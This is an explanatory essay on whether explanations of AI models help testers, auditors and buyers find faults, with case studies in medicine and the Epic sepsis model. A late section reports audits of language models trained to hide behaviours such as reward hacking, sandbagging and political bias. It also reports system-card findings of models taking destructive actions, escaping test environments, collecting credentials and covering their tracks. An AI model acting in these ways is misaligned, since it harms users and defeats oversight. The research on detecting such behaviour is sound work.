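The method needs access to the inside of the network, which outsiders rarely have, and a set of pictures for every concept. The score measures how often the concept raises the output, but not by how much. If the X-rays with drains also come from older machines, the direction may partly represent the machine. Most importantly, the method can only test for the influence of drains if the tester thinks to check for it.

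### Surrogate models and fidelity

To build a surrogate model, the tester runs many cases through the opaque model and trains a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the opaque model's outputs rather than the real outcomes. This is quick and produces a set of rules that a doctor can read from top to bottom. Testers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the opaque model's outputs.

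fidelity = cases in which both models give the same output ÷ all cases

Suppose a surrogate for the risk score has a fidelity of 96% on 10,000 patients, so the two models disagree on 400 of them. The risk score makes 500 serious errors overall, and 300 of these are among those 400 patients.

| | Serious errors by the risk score | All other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agrees | 200 | 9,400 | 9,600 |
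| Surrogate disagrees | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The provider can truthfully publish a fidelity of 96% for the tree, because that is the overall figure. But the fidelity is only 40% for the serious errors, compared with 98.9% for the other cases, so a doctor who studies the tree will not find the behaviour behind 60% of the serious errors.

If the tree's disagreements with the model were unrelated to the model's errors, only about 20 of the 500 errors would fall among them. There is reason to expect more, because a small tree gets the best fidelity by copying the model's main pattern and dropping its odd exceptions, and the model may well be wrong in those exceptions. A provider should therefore report fidelity separately for the cases the model gets wrong.

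If the only possible outputs are "alarm" and "no alarm", the surrogate must be right whenever it disagrees with a wrong risk score. In this example, the small tree avoids 300 of the serious errors and adds at most 100 errors of its own, so the hospital might be better off using the tree, which was meant only to explain the risk score, in place of the risk score itself.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a surrogate could predict the outputs fairly well from race, which the model never uses. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores and claimed that they depended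 on race. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates only as showing how similar decisions could be made.

### Reports of where errors cluster

The methods so far don't directly show an overseer which patients the score gets wrong. A tester can find these patients by studying the model's mistakes instead of its reasoning. *Explainability*, an engineering guide to complying with the AI Act, counts statistical analysis of prediction errors as a form of explanation, along with "challenge datasets" that engineers design to find a model's limits.

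The simplest version is an error rate for each group of patients. Suppose that 240 of the 500 serious errors concern the 600 patients on dialysis. The error rate is then 40% for them and 2.8% for everyone else. A nurse can use this without understanding the model, because she knows who is on dialysis. If the tester does not know which groups to check, they can look for them by training a small decision tree, this time to predict whether the model will be wrong instead of what it will output.

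The tester needs the true outcomes and enough patients in each group. The search also produces false alarms. Molnar and colleagues calculate that someone who checks 50 irrelevant inputs at the usual 5% significance level has a 92% chance of finding at least one that looks important. The same calculation applies to 50 independent groups, and there are usually far more. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient give 760 groups defined by two facts and 9,120 defined by three. The tester should therefore check whether the finding for any suspicious group holds in new patients.

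Confirming a cluster does not reveal its cause, so the provider may not know how to fix it. The report also cannot include groups that nobody recorded, such as patients who have stopped taking a drug without telling anyone, or groups that were missing from the test data.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has repaired some of these weaknesses. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that common models are often badly miscalibrated when testers remove or alter inputs. A model is calibrated if, for example, predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. They also proved that miscalibration distorts importance scores.

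measured value of a set of inputs = baseline bias + information the model gets from the set − calibration error

The baseline bias arises when the model's output with every input altered differs from how often each outcome occurs. A set of inputs can therefore look less valuable than it is only because the model is overconfident when the other inputs are missing.

ReCalX adjusts the model's confidence according to how many inputs the tester has altered, without changing the model's top answer. Its developers tested it by ranking inputs by importance with and without ReCalX, deleting the top inputs in each ranking and retraining the model. Deleting the inputs that matter most should increase the model's error most. On a dataset about electricity, deleting the top three inputs increased the error measure by 33% with ReCalX and by 24% without it, so the ordinary ranking had missed inputs that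 mattered more. Standard recalibration, which uses only unaltered cases, raised one image model's worst calibration error from 0.26 to 0.31, while ReCalX reduced it to below 0.01. A provider that calibrated its model in the standard way could therefore still publish a poor ranking.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) address combinations such as the transplant rule by looking for a small set of inputs that nearly determines the output.

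relevance of a set = probability that two random cases that match on the set get the same output

For the transplant program, the relevance is 0.5 with no inputs, 0.5 with either input alone, and 1 with both. A greedy search, which adds the most helpful input at each step, stops without adding either because neither raises the relevance on its own. Koriche and Bounia instead use Fourier analysis, which breaks the model's behaviour down into the contributions of different combinations of inputs. They tested both methods on artificial rules of this kind. Their method found the best set in all 130 runs, while the greedy search found it in 7 of the 120 runs in which the rule involved two or more inputs.

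The new method's advantage was much smaller on nine real datasets. It found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy search, but the greedy search never fell short by more than 1.8 percentage points of relevance. The greedy search also took a fraction of a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes to find a set of five inputs on five of the datasets. Pure combination effects may be rare in practice, but these datasets had at most 20 inputs, which the researchers had reduced to yes-or-no values.

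For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, the best set of three inputs was whether a person is over 31, whether they are under 25, and whether they have more than two prior offences. Two people who match on all three get the same prediction 86% of the time. This summary leaves out what the prediction is and whether it is correct. The method also assumes that inputs are independent, which is false for vital signs, and it takes several hours for about 60 inputs.

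There may be no general way to find explanations that are both readable and faithful. Oh cites proofs that finding them is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Koriche and Bounia avoid this problem by keeping the set of inputs small and accepting an approximate answer.

### Models that are readable by construction

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results.

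score = baseline + curve for age + curve for breathing rate + …

The curves look like partial dependence graphs, but they are the model itself, not a summary of it. If the blood-draw hour contributes 12 points at three in the morning, anyone can see this, and the provider can delete the term and refit the model. But a purely additive model cannot represent the transplant rule, because no single curve for the donor's sex works for both kinds of recipient. The modeller has to notice the combination, or have a program search for it, and then add a joint term.

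A rule list is even simpler. It is a series of if-then statements, and the first one whose condition is met determines the output. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. A computer found the rules by searching the data.

Readable models take more skill to build, and not every additive model is readable. A person can check each part of a model with 200 curves and 50 joint terms and still have no idea what the whole will do. Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A person also cannot tell from the formula whether the model works in another hospital, so the provider still has to test it.

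### Explain the opaque model or replace it?

Rudin argues that companies should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so the model would be unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and users cannot tell which, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Engineers also have to debug both the model and its explanation when something goes wrong.

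Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate than interpretable ones, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from being able to read its models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Molnar and colleagues cite similar results in credit scoring and predicting heart disease, and recommend a complex model only if its advantage is large enough to matter.

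Rudin also worries about how judges use the COMPAS score, which does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take this into account themselves, but she suspects that many do not know it is missing. With a readable model, they could see that it is. She thinks opaque models survive partly because companies can't charge much for three short rules.

By contrast, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation need not copy a model's workings to be useful. Doctors' accounts of their own judgments often do not match how they reached them, yet we rely on those accounts. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false. Similarly, an approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. Hatherley and colleagues would combine such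 explanations with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weak spots. The AI Act requires roughly the same information in the instructions for use.

This is a reasonable defence of giving explanations to doctors, but a weaker argument for using them to control system performance. Much of the evidence concerns explanations of single outputs. Hatherley and colleagues also accept that explanations may not reliably reveal when a model relies on spurious correlations, and detecting this is a major reason providers want global explanations.

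Oh's defence has a similar limit, because it concerns scientists who use a model to learn about the world. If an explanation of a risk score suggests that a protein causes heart failure, researchers can test this in a laboratory, and it matters little whether the explanation described the model correctly. An authority that inspects the score, however, wants to know about the model itself.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong holds for surrogates, which stand in for the whole model, but not for statements such as "the error doubles when we shuffle breathing rates". Such a statement leaves out almost everything about the model, but it can be exactly true. Rudin would call it a summary of the model's behaviour rather than an explanation, and providers would do well to adopt her wording.

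The main disagreement is about whether a readable model of similar accuracy exists, which depends on the task. Rudin believes that some kinds of readability are possible even for images without a loss of accuracy, but a model made of three rules cannot interpret an X-ray or answer a patient's questions in plain English. Her argument is strongest for tasks like a risk score based on vital signs and blood tests, where the provider can build both models and compare them. In the earlier ward example, 20 of 1,000 patients deteriorate and the opaque score catches 16. If an additive model also catches 16 with no more false alarms, it is hard to see why anyone should buy the opaque one. If it catches only 12, using it would mean missing four more deteriorating patients in every 1,000 patients, and the hospital should know that before it chooses.

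## Do such explanations help testers find faults before release?

An explanation can lead to a repair before release only if someone at the provider learns of a fault from it. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025) expect providers to use explanations in this way to improve their models, and auditors to use them to check compliance with the law. They argue that explainability should be the foundation of oversight because nobody can define every risk in advance and test for it.

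The hope that explanations will help testers find faults before release comes in large part from a few well-known cases in which researchers used explanations to expose serious faults in models with excellent accuracy. Later studies, in which researchers planted faults and watched other people look for them, had much less encouraging results.

### Three faults behind good accuracy figures

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate method produced rules that people could read. One of these rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. This matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that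 they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The team could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by deleting asthma from the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team abandoned the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia.

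Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model consisted of 56 graphs, ten of them for pairs of inputs. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, probably because these patients receive care sooner and more aggressively. The 1990s team had not known about the chest pain pattern because their rule-learning method had produced no rule about it, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work.

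The readable model was also accurate. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the best opaque model tested.

No accuracy test on those records could have exposed the asthma fault, because the test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients in the records died, and that 15% would have died if they had stayed at home. A model that predicts 5% would score better on the test records than one that predicts 15%, so a provider that repairs the fault will see its accuracy figure fall slightly.

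In the second case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both scored very well on a standard collection of 9,963 images. It used heatmaps, which are local explanations that colour each part of an image according to how much it contributed to the output. In photographs of horses, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. The other classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming the source of the photograph. Cutting the tag out made that classifier's evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

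The accuracy figures did not reveal this because the tags were in the test images too. The researchers then found a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the better of the two. They had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 types of object by eye without noticing anything wrong. But when they used software to group similar heatmaps, they saw that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of padding added to make each image square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually a smooth blue, like the sky. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

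The third case is from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built such a system in the same way for their paper *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained it on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, reported that the team had suspected from the start that this would be a problem.

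The first evidence came from an ordinary test, in which the system did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The test could not show why, so the researchers turned to heatmaps. These often highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also arrows, the edges of the image, and the small markers that radiographers use to show left and right. The researchers then swapped these markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19, which changed the predicted odds of disease significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

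DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network in another hospital can miss a spurious cue. They found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both collections. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on sex will do well in both, and the provider will wrongly conclude that it has learned to recognise the disease.

These cases show that explanations can expose faults that do not appear in accuracy figures, but not how often this happens, because researchers seldom publish papers about heatmaps in which they found no faults.

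### When the tester does not know what to look for

To measure how well explanations expose faults, researchers need models whose faults they know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they trained a network to judge a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the spurious cue instead of the tag. They repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

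They then checked for the fault by adding the cue to new images from other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this switched its output to the class linked with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time for all three cues.

An ideal heatmap for a faulty model would highlight only the cue. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the actual heatmaps resembled this ideal, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and above 0.75 is high. For hand X-rays with the tag, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. For the blurred background, they scored between 0.13 and 0.21, so a tester would have had little chance of noticing that cue.

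Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that image contrast and sharpness can act as spurious cues in real COVID-19 X-rays, because they depend on the equipment and its settings. A heatmap is badly suited to exposing such a cue because it can show where in an image the evidence lies, while sharpness is a property of the whole image.

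Heatmaps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged hand X-rays to sound models, which ignored the tag, the heatmaps still resembled an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A tester who sees a bright tag therefore cannot conclude that the model uses it. This makes some real findings hard to interpret. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heatmaps that highlighted the lower lungs but also tubes, monitor wires and annotations, and says only that these may be spurious cues.

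TCAV, which tests a network for concepts the tester chooses, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the results for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly, so a radiologist who checked only such concepts would have passed the faulty model.

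The conclusion about unknown cues can be disputed. Adebayo and colleagues imitated a tester who does not know the cue by comparing heatmaps from faulty and sound models on images without it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the faulty and sound models' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. The fault had therefore changed the heatmaps, but a tester with a single model could not have made this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues and argues that some may.

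The setup is also harder than many real tests. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag because they looked at heatmaps of images that contained it. A provider that tests on images from the same source as its training data will usually have some that contain the cue. It would then have a chance of noticing a visible tag, but would need a follow-up experiment to rule out a false alarm.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told some participants about possible spurious cues and left the others to find out for themselves. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

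| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the possible cues and saw concept test results clearly rejected the faulty model. Among people who had not been warned, heatmaps or concept tests lowered the typical answer for the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. These people seem to have become uneasy without working out what was wrong. Their unease is useful if the provider responds with more tests, but not if it counts a 3 as approval.

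### Data scientists who miss what is on the screen

An explanation can show a fault clearly without anyone noticing it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a tutorial and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six received an additive model with its graphs, and five received an opaque model with SHAP explanations.

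The researchers prepared six issues that data scientists commonly face and asked participants a question about each. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a request for more testing. Participants still identified only 2.5 issues on average, while rating their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

The average conceals an even worse result. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, but they hardly needed a graph for that. Four of the other issues were faults that the researchers had planted in the data:

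- For a tenth of the high earners, they had replaced the person's age with 38, the average age. This created a sharp peak in predicted income at 38. Four participants noticed a problem.
- They had split federal employees into three categories with different names. One participant noticed.
- They had included education twice, in two forms, which made each appear less important. Three participants noticed.
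- They had grouped working hours into arbitrary bands. Three participants noticed.

Participants spotted these faults 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the questions pointed them to the right graphs. One participant said of the peak at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

The study had only 11 participants and no group without tools, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped or hurt. Kaur and colleagues followed it with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw the real explanations, and others saw explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were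 paying some attention. But they were about as confident in the explanations as the other group and about as willing to use the model. Across the whole survey, 18.3% rated the model's readiness low, 14.2% were neutral, and about two thirds thought it was ready.

People who used the additive model answered factual questions about the graphs more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the task less tiring. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models. But the graphs showed the peak at 38 and did not prompt people to ask why it was there. In the pneumonia case, the researchers noticed the asthma graph because they knew that asthma is dangerous.

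### Finding the groups that a model gets wrong

Groups of cases that a model often gets wrong are harder to find among photographs than in a table of patients, because photographs have no columns recording details such as whether they were taken in snow. Slice discovery algorithms group similar-looking images that the model often gets wrong. A person then has to look at each group and say what the images have in common.

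Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get this right. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any faults in it. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 batches of images, and the researchers made another 20 by picking at random from the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 batches of 20 images and described a group that the model seemed to handle badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

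The researchers then collected new images to fit the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Source of the batch | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. This is still the best result for unknown faults in any of these experiments, because nearly three quarters of the students' ideas were right even though nobody had told them what to look for.

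People could not tell their correct descriptions from their incorrect ones by looking at the batch. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were no more reliable than average; 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Three students described each batch, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the batches.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms mislead people because they select only errors. Suppose that a model misses 10% of giraffes, whether or not there is a fence in the picture. An algorithm can still collect 20 missed giraffes behind fences. The batch looks convincing because it leaves out the hundreds of giraffes behind fences that the model detected. A provider that trusted the batch might then spend months collecting pictures of giraffes behind fences. Testers can check for this error as the researchers did, by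 gathering new examples of the suspected group and measuring the error rate.

### Confirming a suspicion and finding a new fault

In these experiments, explanations work best when the tester already suspects the fault, which is also when the tester needs them least. A provider that suspects its patient risk score of relying on the hour of the blood draw can copy 1,000 patient records, change every hour from three in the morning to noon, and see whether the scores fall. If they do, the score uses the hour. The provider doesn't need a heatmap for this test, and the result is more convincing than a heatmap would be. Lapuschkin and colleagues convinced their readers in the same way, by pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

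Explanations are therefore useful mainly because they can lead testers to suspect faults that nobody had thought of. The graph for chest pain and the sorted heatmaps of aeroplanes both did this. In both cases the researchers had an overview of the whole model, either as a complete set of graphs or as groups made from the heatmaps of a whole dataset. The aeroplane case shows the value of an overview especially well, because the same researchers had missed the fault when they looked through the heatmaps individually.

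A provider can give the explanations to people who know the field, such as night nurses, and ask them what looks odd before asking whether the model is ready. It can also ask several people separately, since the students in Johnson's study often came up with different ideas from the same images. Many of these ideas will be wrong, so the provider needs the time and data to test each one. A provider that can run only a few follow-up experiments will get little out of a long list of suspicions.

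Testers should also keep running tests in other hospitals. The test on Spanish X-rays showed that the COVID-19 system had a fault without anyone having to guess the cause. Explanations are a useful addition to such tests because they can expose cues that work in both hospitals.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

Finding faults is harder with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A risk-scoring system produces one number from a fixed list of inputs, but a language model can respond to any request, and a fault may appear only in a few unusual conversations. Researchers study the problem with blind audits, in which one team trains a model to behave badly in a particular way and other people try to discover the bad behavior.

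In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way its training measured success. In another 2025 audit, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only observe the models' outputs could not identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes both results in its review of earlier work and points out that the main drawback of using human teams is that nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

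Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They gave each copy of an open language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models.

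The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, interviewed each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any of the guesses was right. They audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

This design allows a direct comparison between behavioural testing and explanation, because some tools only gave the agent new ways to question the model, while others analysed the numbers the model computes internally. A sparse autoencoder breaks these numbers down into features that people can label, such as "AI regulation". An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe the numbers in words.

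| Tools given to the agent | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best sets were all forms of behavioural testing in which a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts. This variety was essential, as the agent did no better than with ordinary chat when it had to write the prompts for the same three techniques itself.

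The tools that looked inside the model helped only with the easier models. For models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had learned from example conversations instead, the rate hardly changed. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the agent perform slightly worse. For the hardest models, which had both the example conversations and the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

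Interpretability tools did help in some cases. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. The activation oracle led it to the answer in 14 of 16, but two of the behavioural tools did so in 15.

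The agent also failed in ways similar to the humans. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder displayed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was an excellent clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Like the data scientists who saw the peak at 38, it did not form the right hypothesis from the evidence. Steering models towards honesty was harmful because they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

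*AuditBench* probably makes some parts of the task look too easy. Training a model narrowly to have one fault may leave clearer traces inside it than a fault that arises by accident. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, and nine of the agent's ten guesses could be wrong without affecting its result, so the success rates do not measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to find fault with a sound model. But the results may also understate how useful the tools are, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of them.

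### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Some developers now analyse the internal workings of their language models before release and report the results in a system card, which describes a new model and how it was tested. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model behaved about as well in tests as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos Preview. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic describes the overall level of misaligned behaviour as low.

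Interpretability analyses, which examine what happens inside the model, indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it was taking them. The behavioural tests could not establish this, and it affects how the developer should fix the fault. If a model deletes a user's files because it has not recognised that this is forbidden, the developer can give it clearer rules or more examples. If it recognises this and deletes the files anyway, clearer rules will probably not help much, and the developer should look at what the training rewarded.

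Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) also includes a behavioural audit. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, the audit used about 30 measures over 2,300 sessions and found improvements on nearly all the safety measures. Earlier versions had broken out of restricted test environments, collected credentials and deliberately covered up their actions. The final version did these things far less. The internal analysis suggested that the model was reckless partly because what the summary calls positive emotions led it to deliberate less and act on impulse.

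In both reports, the dangerous actions were visible in the model's behaviour, and the internal analysis helped to explain them. Explaining a known fault is more modest than finding one that nobody suspected, but it can help a developer avoid the wrong repair. It is hard to judge how well the analysis would have done alone, because researchers who know that a model has deleted files also know which internal features to examine. A developer could test this by giving the model to a second team that has not seen the behavioural results and comparing the two teams' lists of faults.

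## Can outsiders rely on what a provider discloses?

A provider that finds a fault in its own system can repair it, disclose it or keep quiet. Disclosure duties are meant to make it harder to keep quiet. If a company has to publish how many deteriorating patients its risk score misses, hospitals can buy the score that misses the fewest, so the company has a reason to improve the figure before publishing it. Authorities can also question the company about a poor figure, and courts can hold it to what it published.

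Buyers can rely on a provider's disclosure only if it includes the facts that matter to them, in a form they can compare with disclosures for rival products. Someone outside the company must also be able to check it, because a provider that won't be caught has little reason not to exaggerate. A sepsis warning system in American hospitals shows how hard these conditions are to meet, even when the provider publishes nothing false.

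### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

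Epic's documentation listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model. They evaluated the scores it had already produced during 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of only 0.63. The table shows the results at the alert threshold their hospital had adopted.

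| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and seven out of eight alerts were false. Only 183 alerts concerned sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients a warning could have helped most.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes Epic's reply that the threshold was rather low and that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the gap in AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

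### Why the two figures differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis patients from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore measured how well the model predicted that doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the one American health authorities use, and discarded any score that came after a clinician had acted.

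The model also used antibiotics as an input. Like the hour of the blood draw, this input reflects what the staff already suspect. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and the score rises. The alert is then correct but gives the doctor no new information.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

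Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control performance through disclosure, because a hospital could have read an accurate figure and still bought a poor early warning system, unless it knew how Epic had defined sepsis and at what point Epic had stopped counting scores.

Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, because customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements. Others could not, and the researchers complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". No single accuracy figure could have served every customer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The model did worse in hospitals with more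 sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Alerts from a model with a poor AUC may still help patients. In a randomised study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings. Neither Epic's figure nor Michigan's measures whether the alerts help patients, which is presumably what a hospital cares about most.

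### What has happened since

Epic released a second version in 2022 that used an international definition of sepsis and let hospitals adjust the model to their own records. The criticism may have contributed to the new version but did not start the work on it. Epic told reporters that development began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan team published, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

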